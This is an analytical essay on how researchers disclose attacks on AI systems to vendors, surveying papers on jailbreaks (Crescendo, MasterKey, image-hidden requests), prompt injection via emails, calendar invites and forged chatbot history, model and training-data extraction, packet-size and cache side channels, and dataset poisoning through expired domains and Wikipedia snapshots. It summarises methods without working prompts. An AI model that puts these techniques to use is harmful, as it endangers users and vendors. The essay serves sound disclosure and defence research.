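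That answer deals with the authors' incentives but offers less protection to the people an attack might harm. Rejection denies the authors the prestige of a leading conference, but anyone can use a working jailbreak from a preprint server as easily as one from the proceedings. Telling the vendor about the flaw in time matters more for users than rejecting the paper.

It is unclear how often the conferences reject papers that attack machine learning models over disclosure. Hantke and colleagues name no such paper, but these rejections could go unreported because committees keep submissions confidential and rejected authors have little reason to publicize the decision. Hantke and colleagues suggest publishing anonymized rejection decisions so that others can see where the limits are. This would be especially useful for jailbreaks, since authors could learn whether committees treat jailbreaks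 as vulnerabilities.

Junior researchers also told the group that they had little idea how ethics committees work. The program chairs of USENIX Security 2026 published a transparency report between the two submission cycles. USENIX linked to it from the submission site for the second cycle and recommended it to authors curious about how the conference makes decisions. Authors in that cycle could therefore read about the process without waiting for the chairs' message at the end.

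### Criticism published with accepted papers

Chairs have sometimes published a controversial paper with a statement on ethics on its first page because they did not want to reject it or accept it without comment. Hantke and colleagues give as examples the 2015 study of internet censorship and a 2021 NDSS paper on tracking people through favicons, the small website icons in browser tabs.

Interviewees disagreed about the practice. A senior researcher said the statement was meant to make the decision transparent, and a program chair saw it as a warning to others. Another chair thought the stigma would discourage similar work. Others objected that the paper still sets a precedent, and that readers who find the preprint may never see the statement. The practice also rewards authors whose results are interesting enough to outweigh the ethical objections.

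Such a statement would do little to prevent misuse of an attack on a model, because the paper would still describe the method. It suits cases in which the committee objects to how the authors ran the experiments but sees no great danger in publishing the results. If the attack itself is the danger, the chairs need to ask for redactions or reject the paper.

Since 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has published a meta-review with every accepted paper, including reviewers' criticisms. Meta-reviews are now fewer than 500 words long. Authors receive a draft with the acceptance notice, and a shepherd removes any concerns that the authors' revisions have resolved. Authors can also publish a reply of up to the same length.

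Every accepted paper has a meta-review, so having one carries no stigma. The organizers introduced meta-reviews to make decisions more transparent and to limit the changes reviewers could demand, so ethics is only one subject a meta-review may cover. A committee could use one to note, for example, that the authors had notified one vendor but not a second whose model was also vulnerable.

Hantke and colleagues proposed a separate meta-review for ethics, which scored 3.90 out of 5. Junior researchers liked it slightly more than senior ones, some of whom doubted anyone would read it. One senior interviewee feared it would expose details better kept private, such as a decision to break a law in a minor way for the research. Authors who broke a company's terms of service to test its model might share this worry.

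Public meta-reviews are limited evidence of how reviewers judge ethics. If a meta-review raises no ethical concern, the reviewers may have had none, or the authors may have resolved their concerns before publication. Rejected papers have no public meta-review, so papers rejected on ethical grounds are missing from the record.

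## Jailbreak and prompt injection papers on commercial models

There is no public record of rejected papers, but published ones include the researchers' own accounts of what they told vendors. Some accounts give a timeline and the vendor's reply, while others are a single undated sentence. These accounts probably show better conduct than the average submission would, since most come from papers that satisfied reviewers. In the papers below, vendors fixed faults in their own code and settings more readily than weaknesses in a model's general behaviour.

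### Early jailbreak papers

Users were trading jailbreaks online before most researchers studied them. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They tested the prompts on six models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Five of the prompts had success rates of 95 per cent on the OpenAI models, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

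The team presented the work at ACM CCS in 2024. It had reported the findings to OpenAI, to the organizations behind three other tested models (Zhipu AI, Databricks and LMSYS), and to FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website that can take prompts down but cannot change a model. When the team submitted the paper, only LMSYS had acknowledged the report, although the researchers write that FlowGPT's security team was investigating. They give no dates and do not list Google among the organizations they told.

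At NDSS the same year, *MasterKey* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presented a language model trained to write jailbreaks automatically. About 22 per cent of its attempts succeeded across GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Baidu's Ernie. The team had left Ernie out of a preliminary comparison because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts, the risk to researchers that Longpre and colleagues described.

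Deng's team writes that it "promptly" reported successful jailbreaks to the providers, but its ethics statement does not include the date or any reply. The team also decided not to release its complete set of jailbreak prompts until the providers had properly addressed the problem. Whether a provider has met that condition is hard to tell, because the provider could block every prompt in the set and the team's trained model could still produce new ones.

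Neither conference required an ethics section at the time, so these records are thinner than a committee would expect today.

### Jailbreaks that work on many models

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, a jailbreak that leads a model towards forbidden content through a series of harmless-looking questions. In automated tests, it succeeded at least once on 49 of 50 harmful tasks with GPT-4 and on all 50 with Gemini Pro. The paper appeared at USENIX Security 2025, the first edition to require ethics sections. Its disclosure record is the fullest of the jailbreak papers in this section.

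The researchers notified OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic before submitting the paper, and gave them three months before publication. They sent the companies worked examples and their automated attack tool, and confirmed that their messages had arrived, in some cases by writing to several people at one company. No company complained or asked for more time. One company, which the researchers do not name, worked with them to improve its filters.

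The other companies may have found three months enough, or they may not have considered the jailbreak urgent. Meta released Llama 3 soon after the paper first went online in April 2024, and the researchers later found that Crescendo worked on it in all ten tasks they tried by hand. Meta had known about the attack for some months before the release, but it may have learned of it too late to change the model's training.

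*Odysseus* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an NDSS 2026 paper, describes a way to hide harmful requests and answers inside ordinary-looking images so that a service's filters miss them. It reports success rates of up to 99 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-4o, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 and xAI's Grok-3. The ethics section states that the researchers told all three companies, but gives no date and mentions no reply. The code is public.

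Readers therefore cannot tell how long the companies had to prepare. The statement would probably satisfy the current NDSS call, but an IEEE S&P committee would need at least a date to check that the authors had met the rebuttal deadline. Li's team may have told the reviewers more than it put in the paper.

Two preprints suggest that outsiders still struggle to get an answer from AI companies. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) says that the researchers contacted OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026. The disclosure process was still open when they submitted the paper, and they report no fix. They still share a database of attack features and prompt templates so that others can reproduce the results.

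*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes each attempt to reach a vendor. The team wrote to Anthropic's user safety mailbox in April 2026 and again on 20 May, but received no meaningful feedback. It found no other route for jailbreak reports, so it wrote to individual safety researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers. OpenAI's support staff thanked the team and passed the findings on. The team also reported to Google twice in one day through Gemini's reporting function, and the paper mentions no reply.

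This is one team's experience, and a company may act on a report without answering it. But it matches what Barton-Cooper and Gleave found when they tried the same kinds of channels. The team calls such findings "inherently complex to fix", which may partly explain the lack of replies.

### When the vendor's own staff write the paper

All three Crescendo researchers work at Microsoft, one of the five companies they notified. They do not need a safe harbor to report to their own employer, they can find the right team, and the company probably knows about the paper long before any program committee does. A committee therefore learns little about coordinated disclosure from this internal report, and the other four notifications matter more.

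None of the tested chat services was Microsoft's. The researchers presumably included the company because it sells access to OpenAI's models and builds products on them. The one success they report is that an unnamed organization improved its filters, and that organization could be Microsoft. If so, the paper contains no evidence that an outside company changed anything.

Working at a large company also makes good practice easier. The researchers could offer team members a mental health program with psychologists and counsellors experienced in supporting people who see harmful material. Their attack tool is part of PyRIT, Microsoft's public toolkit for testing generative AI, so the company will probably keep maintaining it. They argue that developers need the tool because existing tests covered only single-message attacks. That is a reasonable case for releasing it, though Microsoft also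 benefits when other developers adopt its toolkit.

### Prompt injection and the people it harms

In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak involves only the model's provider and a user, while prompt injection also involves the developer of an application that runs on the model. In prompt injection, the attacker may be the application's user, such as someone who makes a shop's chatbot write code at the shop's expense. The attacker may instead control text that the application reads, in which case the user is also a victim.

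A flaw looks much more like an ordinary software vulnerability when it can harm users who have done nothing unusual. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that instructions planted in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document could make Google's Gemini assistants act against their users. The researchers recorded 14 scenarios, which included leaking a user's emails, streaming video of the user and opening the windows of an apartment. They ran every test on their own accounts so that any damage would affect only their own data and homes.

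The researchers sent Google a detailed report with videos through its bug bounty program on 22 February 2025, and at the same time asked a few Google employees to pass it on. Google requested 90 days, until 23 May, to develop and deploy mitigations, and met the researchers online on 6 March. On 26 June it asked them to include its response in the paper, which went online in August.

Google says in its statement that a high-priority effort led to three defences: more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that detect injected instructions. The model can still follow instructions it should ignore, but these defences limit what an attacker can achieve when it does. Google could make these changes because it controls both the model and the assistant.

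The statement gives only the vendor's side, and in it the vendor calls the techniques "theoretical" even though the researchers had filmed them working on live products. Still, none of the jailbreak papers here reports a comparable response. It is hard to dismiss a report as a content problem when it shows an intruder opening someone's windows.

### Faults in a specific interface

*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, IEEE S&P 2025) describes a weakness in the service that lets customers fine-tune Google's Gemini models on their own data. The service returned training feedback that an attacker could use to search for effective prompt injections. These injections succeeded in 65 per cent of cases on one Gemini model and 82 per cent on another, and the computation cost less than $10.

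The researchers notified Google on 18 November 2024. In early April 2025, Google stopped accepting the extreme settings on which the attack relied. The researchers had warned that such limits could inconvenience legitimate customers, who also benefit from fine control over training, but Google evidently accepted that drawback. A first version of the paper had already gone online in January, and a 90-day disclosure window would have ended in mid-February.

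In their plugin study, Kaya and colleagues reported several flaws to the same vendors, which allows a closer comparison. They examined 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website, mostly for small businesses. Eight of these, used on about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking whether anyone had altered it. A visitor could therefore insert messages that the model treated as instructions from the site's owner, which made unwanted behaviour three to eight times more likely.

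In October 2024 the team sent technical reports to the makers of all eight plugins, and four answered within three days. By December, the maker of the most widely used plugin had moved message handling to the server, where visitors cannot edit the messages. Another replied that some features depend on changing messages, so "it's a delicate balance to address this issue". Its plugin remained vulnerable but began to log a warning when it detected a forged message. The remaining makers did not respond or had taken no action when the paper appeared.

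The team also told the makers of those two plugins that text from third parties, such as customer reviews, could carry instructions to the chatbot. Neither acted on this warning, although one company fixed a missing check within about two months. The missing check had a well-known fix, which probably made that decision easier. The other weakness depends on how models treat the text they read, but the lack of a fix cannot fully explain the inaction, since the researchers had built a tool that finds third-party text on a website for about five cents a page.

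Responses to smaller faults followed the same pattern. One maker promptly fixed a plugin that had shown visitors the chatbot's confidential instructions. Another maker had exposed the secret key that a website uses to pay for OpenAI's service, and only partly fixed the problem even after a second notice. So even an ordinary software fault may remain unfixed if the vendor is small or uninterested.

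Kaya's team refers to the plugins by number when describing its disclosure. This makes the unrepaired plugins harder to attack, but it also means a small shop owner cannot tell whether their chatbot is at risk. Writing to thousands of website owners would take a lot of work and reveal the flaw to many more people before a fix existed.

### The records compared

The table shows what the seven main papers state about disclosure. It lists the plugin and Gemini assistant papers by the year they went online.

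| Paper | Products tested | Vendors told, and when | Response | Held back | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, CCS 2024 (jailbreak) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, ChatGLM, Dolly, Vicuna | OpenAI, Zhipu AI, Databricks, LMSYS, FlowGPT; date not stated | LMSYS acknowledged; FlowGPT investigated | Not stated; code and data public | Yes, on a newer ChatGPT version |
| Deng and colleagues, NDSS 2024 (jailbreak) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, Bing Chat, Ernie | The affected providers, "promptly"; date not stated | Not stated | Complete jailbreak dataset | Not stated |
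| Russinovich and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025 (jailbreak) | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama 2 and 3 | OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Anthropic; before submission | One organization improved its filters | Not stated; attack tool public | Not stated for repaired filters |
| Li and colleagues, NDSS 2026 (jailbreak) | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok-3 | OpenAI, Google, xAI; date not stated | Not stated | Not stated; code public | Not stated |
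| Labunets and colleagues, IEEE S&P 2025 (prompt injection) | Gemini models, through the training service | Google; 18 November 2024 | Google limited the settings in April 2025 | Not stated; code public | Yes, of the new limits |
| Kaya and colleagues, 2025 (prompt injection) | 17 chatbot plugins | Eight plugin makers; October 2024 | Four replied; one fixed the main flaw | Plugins numbered, not named | Yes, of the plugins' later state |
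| Nassi and colleagues, 2025 (prompt injection) | Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant | Google; 22 February 2025 | Google deployed several defences | Not stated; videos public | New risk scores |

All three prompt injection papers give at least the month of notification and describe a fix, but none of the four jailbreak papers gives a date. Seven papers are too few to show that this difference holds across the field. It may reflect who writes the papers, since researchers who study software vulnerabilities are used to recording dates.

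Only Deng's team states that it withheld attack prompts. Shen's team had less reason to withhold its prompts, because they were already public and OpenAI could have collected them without a report.

### Where vendors draw the line

Vendors do not always accept prompt injection reports, even when a user would be the victim. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes attacks that lead AI agents to fetch and follow an attacker's material, and it includes replies from four vendors. Cline, which makes a coding agent, replied on 4 March that prompt injection is a risk of any language model and that it would consider warnings or guardrails. Cursor replied on 23 March that the report did not qualify for a bounty because its program excludes cases in which a user asks the AI to run untrusted instructions.

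OpenAI replied through Bugcrowd on 6 May that the content of prompts and responses was out of scope unless the researchers could show a further, directly verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. The researchers also took their findings directly to OpenAI's security engineers. On 6 May, the maintainers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, closed the report because the attack depends on a trusted operator installing the attacker's add-on. They noted that the report did not identify a place in the current code where the attack crosses a security boundary.

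These answers help explain why the plugin maker fixed one flaw and ignored the other. Vendors respond best to reports that identify faulty code or a setting, and many treat the model's tendency to obey planted text as a known risk that users accept. For OpenClaw, the deciding factor was the user's decision to install something. This rule is defensible for software, because people who install malicious programs have traditionally borne part of the responsibility. It fits agents less well if the agent suggests what to install or fetch, since the user may have no reason to distrust the suggestion.

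A vendor that rejects a bounty claim may still have acted on the report. Cursor's reply was about payment, and the company has fixed a different prompt injection flaw before.

Some researchers publish before they have finished notifying vendors. The preprint *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), about prompt injections that stay dormant until a trigger occurs, went online while notification was "under way and not yet complete". The researchers had tested production services only through their own accounts, with invented data. They argue that attackers already use this class of injection, so a public benchmark helps defenders more than its templates help attackers. Even if they are right about the class, a vendor may not know that its own product is vulnerable, and the researchers could easily have sent a short message before posting.

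### Testing again after the report

Few of the papers show whether a vendor's change stopped the attack. Shen and colleagues ran the most useful test of a jailbreak defence, trying their collection of jailbreak prompts on a version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023. About 71 per cent of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time. They inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it, but they do not attribute it to their own report. When they changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48 to 86 per cent.

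Nassi's team recalculated the risk scores assuming that defences were in place, and most risks fell from high or critical to between very low and medium. These scores are estimates of how well the defences should work. Google writes that it validated the defences through extensive internal testing, which outsiders cannot check.

Labunets and colleagues confirmed in April 2025 that the new limits were in force on the Gemini training service. They could not recheck Vertex AI, Google's separate platform for businesses, because of authorization errors, so the same weakness may have remained there. They also noticed that OpenAI had begun to enforce a similar limit around January 2025, before they had prepared any report for that company, so their disclosure did not prompt that change.

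A limit on a setting is easier to verify than a defence against jailbreaks, because the limit applies to every request and anyone with access can try to exceed it. A filter may block the exact prompts in a report but miss close variants, so authors should test reworded prompts as well as the originals before claiming in the camera-ready version that a vendor fixed a jailbreak.

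## Papers that extract models, training data or user prompts

A developer can check an extraction report more easily than a jailbreak report, because it usually knows what the researchers were trying to recover. If they calculate the size of a secret model, for example, the developer can confirm the number. The developer's incentive to act on the report depends on whom the attack harms. Copying a model harms the developer itself. Extracting training data harms the people whose details are in the data, many of whom may never have used the product. Leaked prompts and answers harm the product's users.

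### Copied models

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, a USENIX Security paper, that a customer paying for access to a machine learning model could copy it by collecting enough of its predictions. They copied four models on services run by Amazon and BigML. Each copy took between 650 and 4,013 queries and at most about 35 minutes.

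The team had trained the target models itself, in its own accounts, so no customer lost anything. It told the affected services in February 2016, and its code is public. The services could have made copying harder by returning predictions without confidence scores, but the team could still copy several types of model with up to 100 times as many queries. BigML customers could charge others to use their models, so a copied model might cost the customer money, but only BigML could change the interface.

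*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a later paper by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), describes much closer cooperation with a vendor. It appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference. The researchers recovered exact information about OpenAI's models from numerical scores that the service could return with its answers. They obtained the whole final layer of two older models for less than $20. For GPT-3.5 they recovered only the width, which is often related to a model's total size, and estimated that extracting the final layer of one version would cost about $2,000.

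"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that extracts parameters from commercial language models. OpenAI gave the researchers permission before they extracted any parameters, and later confirmed the results. The researchers then deleted the data. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the width of GPT-3.5, but they did publish the widths of three models that OpenAI had since retired. They notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and sent advance copies of the paper to others that a variant of the attack might affect. OpenAI and Google both restricted their interfaces before the paper came out. The main text gives the order of these events but not their dates.

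Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, and one worked at OpenAI. A university team without such contacts might have found it harder to get permission. Asking for permission also limited the study, because the researchers got it only for OpenAI's models. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's statement that the unpublished width is correct, though a company has little reason to exaggerate an attack on its own product.

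The new restrictions make the attack more expensive but may not prevent it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack costs a tenth as much for a customer who can combine two settings, so a service can raise the cost by forbidding the combination. Removing one of the settings would be a simpler defence, but some customers use it to control what a model writes. Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness at about the same time, so the method would probably not have stayed secret for long even if Carlini and colleagues had not published it.

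*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes how to imitate commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The method trains a new model on their outputs and doesn't depend on any unusual setting. The researchers notified Cohere and OpenAI more than a month before posting the work. They withheld the copied models and the training code, but offered other researchers access on request.

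It is less clear what the companies could do with this warning. The outputs are the product, so a company cannot hide them from paying customers. It could look for customers who buy suspiciously large amounts of output, but someone copying the model can look like a legitimate business with many documents to process. The harm is also mainly commercial, although someone could use a copy to develop attacks that work on the original.

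### Memorised training data

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 600 of 1,800 candidate passages generated with OpenAI's GPT-2 were exact copies. One contained a person's name, postal address, email address, telephone number and fax number. The paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2021.

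The researchers chose GPT-2 because its training text came from the public web and anyone could already download the model. OpenAI, where two of the 12 authors worked, helped them confirm which outputs matched the training text. The researchers redacted personal details in the paper.

They did not argue that public information is harmless. The person had posted the contact details for a software project, and a chatbot takes them out of that context when it gives them to a stranger in an unrelated conversation. This is a good reason to redact such details even when a search engine can find them.

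OpenAI could do little to repair GPT-2 after the report. The main remedies that Carlini and colleagues discuss apply before or during training, so they could improve the next model but not the copies of GPT-2 that people had already downloaded. Removing duplicate documents reduces memorisation but does not prevent it. Differentially private training guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the model, but it can take longer and usually makes the model less useful.

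*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), also published at USENIX Security, recovered more than 100 near-identical copies of training images from the image generators Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. The team printed only pictures of public figures who had chosen to put their images online. It sent an advance copy to the creators of each large model it studied so that they could consider safeguards, but did not specify in its ethics statement how far in advance.

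The researchers wrote that nobody appeared to be suffering immediate harm from the models' lack of privacy. That is plausible for the pictures they printed, but less reassuring for the patients whose medical images, as the researchers note, had unintentionally ended up in LAION, a public collection of training images. The attack on Stable Diffusion concentrated on images with many duplicates, which a model is far more likely to memorise than a photograph posted once. However, some of the text extracted from GPT-2 came from a single document, so appearing in only one document does not reliably protect data from extraction.

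### The ChatGPT timeline

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an unusual kind of request that made ChatGPT drop its normal style and emit memorised text about 150 times as often. ChatGPT had at first seemed to reveal almost no training data. For $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages. The paper and a companion web page, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, give enough dates to reconstruct most of the disclosure timeline.

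| Date in 2023 | Days since discovery | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | 0 | A team member notices the odd behaviour |
| 31 July | 20 | The team matches the output to a public dataset and realises what it has found |
| 30 August | 50 | The team sends OpenAI a draft of the paper |
| 28 November | 140 | The team publishes, 90 days after notifying OpenAI |

The team did not have to fit this schedule around a conference. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) cites what appears to be the reviewed version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, long after the disclosure window closed.

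The disclosure would easily have met the current rule at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which sets the rebuttal deadline as the deadline for notifying vendors. In the second cycle for 2026, authors submitted papers on 13 November and had until 17 February, 96 days later, to submit their rebuttal text. On the same calendar in 2023, the ChatGPT team would have notified OpenAI 75 days before submission and 171 days before the rebuttal deadline. Even if it had submitted on 31 July, with the same interval before the rebuttal, it would have notified OpenAI 66 days before the deadline.

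Publicity would have been a bigger problem. Under the 13 November calendar, the paper would have been in review for only 15 days when the team published it. The team also wrote a web page for general readers, and news sites covered the attack, so the paper would probably have needed an exception to the symposium's rule against wide advertising.

The month between recognising the flaw and reporting it would also be harder to defend under the 2026 USENIX policy, which expects researchers to disclose a flaw when they discover it. By early August, other researchers had found the same trick without realising that the output was training data, and at least one had posted about it. The team could have sent OpenAI a short warning on 31 July and the draft paper later.

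The published timeline has no date for a fix. 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reported that OpenAI had patched the flaw, and 404 Media was unable to repeat the attack. But The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* described an informal test in which GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud still seemed to be affected. One reporter's test is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer's fix may not reach every company that hosts its model.

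On the web page, the researchers distinguish an exploit, a particular way to attack, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. OpenAI could stop the exploit by refusing the unusual request or filtering the output. The vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorised its training data and could be pushed out of its normal behaviour, so a different request might recover the same text. The 90-day window gave OpenAI time to block the exploit, but the researchers considered the vulnerability much harder to repair.

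### Leaked prompts and answers

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) showed that an eavesdropper could partly reconstruct a chatbot's encrypted answers from the sizes of the data packets that carried them. Because an answer often reveals what the user asked, users can lose their privacy even if the model never repeats anything it should not. In tests on GPT-4's answers, the team recovered the general meaning of about 55 per cent of opening passages and 38 per cent of whole answers. The paper listed 11 vulnerable services from nine vendors and three more that might be vulnerable.

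The team wrote in a March 2024 preprint that it had contacted all the vendors and was helping them secure their systems. In the version published at USENIX Security later that year, the team added that it had contacted them around 1 February, when it submitted the paper, through bug bounty programs or other confidential channels. Most vendors acknowledged the flaw and fixed it within a month. Several asked for advice, and the team checked whether their defences worked. OpenAI, Cloudflare and Quora paid bounties.

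Four vendors (Anthropic, Perplexity, Writesonic and CKSource) did not answer repeated messages over six weeks. The researchers made the attack public on 14 March, 42 days after the first notice. This wait was slightly shorter than CERT/CC's standard window and less than half the common 90 days.

The researchers notified vendors at submission, so they would have met the S&P rebuttal deadline. It is harder to judge whether they should have published on day 42. Most vendors had finished their fixes, and the four that hadn't replied had given no sign that more time would help. But publishing the method may have left those four vendors' users exposed, though a vendor could have fixed the flaw without replying.

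The vendors could act quickly because they did not have to retrain a model. They could add random padding to each message, which uses more bandwidth, or send the answer in larger pieces, which makes the chatbot feel slower. Small changes may not be enough, since the attack still worked on nearly 18 per cent of opening passages when OpenAI's service sent two tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

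Cloudflare confirms in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* that the researchers contacted it. According to TechSpot's *Hackers can access your private, encrypted AI assistant chats*, Cloudflare protected its own AI service and its AI Gateway, through which customers can reach models hosted elsewhere. An intermediary can therefore sometimes protect users whose model provider has done nothing.

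Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a new attack on encrypted traffic that builds partly on this work. Encryption hides a message's content, but without compression or padding, the encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. A vendor that fixes one such leak should therefore check what else an eavesdropper can measure.

Shared caches can also leak this kind of information. To save computing power, a service may store its work on one customer's text and reuse it when another request begins with the same words. A reused result usually arrives faster, so an attacker with an ordinary account may be able to infer what somebody else has typed. At NDSS 2025, Wu and colleagues presented an attack that leaks prompts this way, one of several that *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) cites.

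*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that the software looks up stored work by its text, without checking which customer it came from. Adding the customer's identity to the lookup would limit customers to reusing their own results, but the service would then have to process the identical standard instructions that begin many requests separately for each customer. As a compromise, *CachePrune* (2026) proposes that customers share only the parts of the stored work that the system has not identified as sensitive, so its protection depends on recognising sensitive text correctly.

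Researchers who find this timing flaw may need to notify both the maintainers of the serving software and the companies that run it. Many companies run open-source software such as vLLM, so its maintainers could change the default for everyone who installs the update. But companies still have to install it, and may decide that faster answers are worth the risk. Timing attacks can become unreliable on a busy server, so a report should include the load at which the researchers tested. Otherwise a vendor can reasonably object that the attack may not work in normal use.

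### Where notification works and where it does not

What a vendor can achieve depends mostly on the source of the leak.

| Source of the leak | Main party harmed | What a vendor can change | What may remain exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed scores from a model's interface | Developer | Restrict the settings | Slower or more expensive versions of the attack |
| A model's ordinary outputs | Developer | Watch for bulk collection | The outputs sold to every customer |
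| Memorised data in a hosted model | People in the data | Filter requests and answers; train the next model differently | Memorised data that another method can reach |
| Memorised data in an open-weight model | People in the data | Train the next release differently | All downloaded copies |
| Sizes of encrypted packets | Users | Pad or group the messages | Other measurable features of the traffic |
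| A cache shared between customers | Users | Separate the customers | Little, if the separation is complete |

Restricting a setting, padding messages and separating caches are ordinary engineering tasks that do not require deciding what a model should refuse to discuss. The vendor can also check the results of an extraction attack against its own records, as OpenAI did with the widths of its models. A dispute about a jailbreak may depend on how harmful an answer is, which records cannot settle.

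Developers also have a stronger interest in fixing leaks of models and user prompts than leaks of training data. They want to protect their models from competitors, and customers may leave if their conversations leak. The people in the training data are often not customers, and a developer that confirms memorisation may help someone sue over copyright or privacy.

The difference between extraction and jailbreak papers may partly reflect who wrote them. Florian Tramèr co-wrote five of the papers above, and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote four of those five. Their habits explain much of the good record on training data and copied models. Several of their co-authors worked at Google or OpenAI, which probably made it easier to reach the right people. The response to Weiss and colleagues is better evidence that the kind of flaw matters, because they worked at a university and still persuaded most vendors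 to make changes within a month.

Notifying a vendor makes less sense when no single vendor seems responsible. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) examines whether a question in one language can recover email addresses, telephone numbers and Twitter handles that a model memorised in another. The researchers did not formally notify anyone, because all the models were open-weight and the finding concerned multilingual training in general. They offer the data only for research, to people who contact them directly.

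Their reasoning is understandable, since no developer could repair the copies people had already downloaded. But the team that attacked ChatGPT sent early drafts to the creators of the open models it had studied, including LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral. Sending a draft takes little effort, and the recipients can clean the data for their next release. Telling the dataset's host may be even more useful, because removing personal details from the dataset would help everyone who later trains a model on it.

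The vendor's wishes can also conflict with the public interest. OpenAI asked Carlini's team to withhold a number that would have interested competitors but also researchers who study the size of commercial models. Agreeing was reasonable because the paper's argument did not depend on the exact number. Authors would have much less reason to agree if a vendor asked them to hide that its model leaks telephone numbers.

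Telling the vendor does not inform the people whose data leaked. Authors could write to them, but this may be impractical when an attack recovers thousands of passages, and a message from a stranger who has found their private details can alarm people. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires authors who handle personally identifiable information to explain in detail how they have limited the harm to the people concerned. Redacting the paper hides personal details from its readers, but the developer still has to stop the model from revealing them. The confidential report should therefore identify the affected records precisely enough for the developer to find them.

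## Papers that poison training data or retrieval sources

When a model leaks data, the company that runs it can change the model or the service around it. Poisoning enters earlier, through material the company collected from others, so the party best placed to stop it may be outside the company, such as a dataset's host or the operator of a website, code repository or search index. Authors may have to notify several of these parties, and some won't expect a security report.

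Notice comes too late for models that have already learned from poisoned data, because they keep what they learned even after the host cleans the data. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes methods for making a model forget selected data as impractical for large generative models, which leaves a developer with few options except going back to an older version. Retrieval sources are easier to repair because the operator can delete the planted text before the next question.

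The table lists who can act in each case. Its first three rows draw on *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), an IEEE S&P 2024 paper with an unusually full disclosure record.

| Where planted material enters | Who can act | Possible remedy | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that a dataset lists by web address | The dataset's maintainer; the maker of the download tool | Publish fingerprints of the original files and check them | Earlier downloads and the models trained on them |
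| Wikipedia pages copied into a periodic snapshot | Wikimedia | Copy the pages in random order, or hold the snapshot for review | Old snapshots |
| A general crawl of the web | No single party | Trust only material that appears on many sites | Anything an attacker can place on many sites |
| A company's retrieval database | Its operator | Delete the text; limit who can add to the database | Answers already given |

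### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses. When a domain name in the list expires, its next owner can serve a different picture from the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Earlier research had found that this share was enough for some poisoning attacks.

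A dataset can be vulnerable to poisoning as soon as it is released. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released in August 2022, 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that were for sale for less than $1,000.

The second attack exploits the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that training sets use. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach a page can change the page just beforehand. Volunteers remove most vandalism from the website quickly, but the change stays in the snapshot. The researchers estimated that 6.5 per cent of English articles were open to this, and the median for other languages was 8.2 per cent. Both figures ignore Wikipedia's blocks on abusive users and its limits on rapid editing, so a real attacker would probably reach fewer pages.

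### Showing the danger without poisoning anything

For "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical", the researchers had to show that their attacks were practical without corrupting data that other people would use. They bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the images once hosted there. Their servers returned an error, which standard download tools skip. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody contacted them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker with the same domains could have poisoned. Their review board classed the study as exempt.

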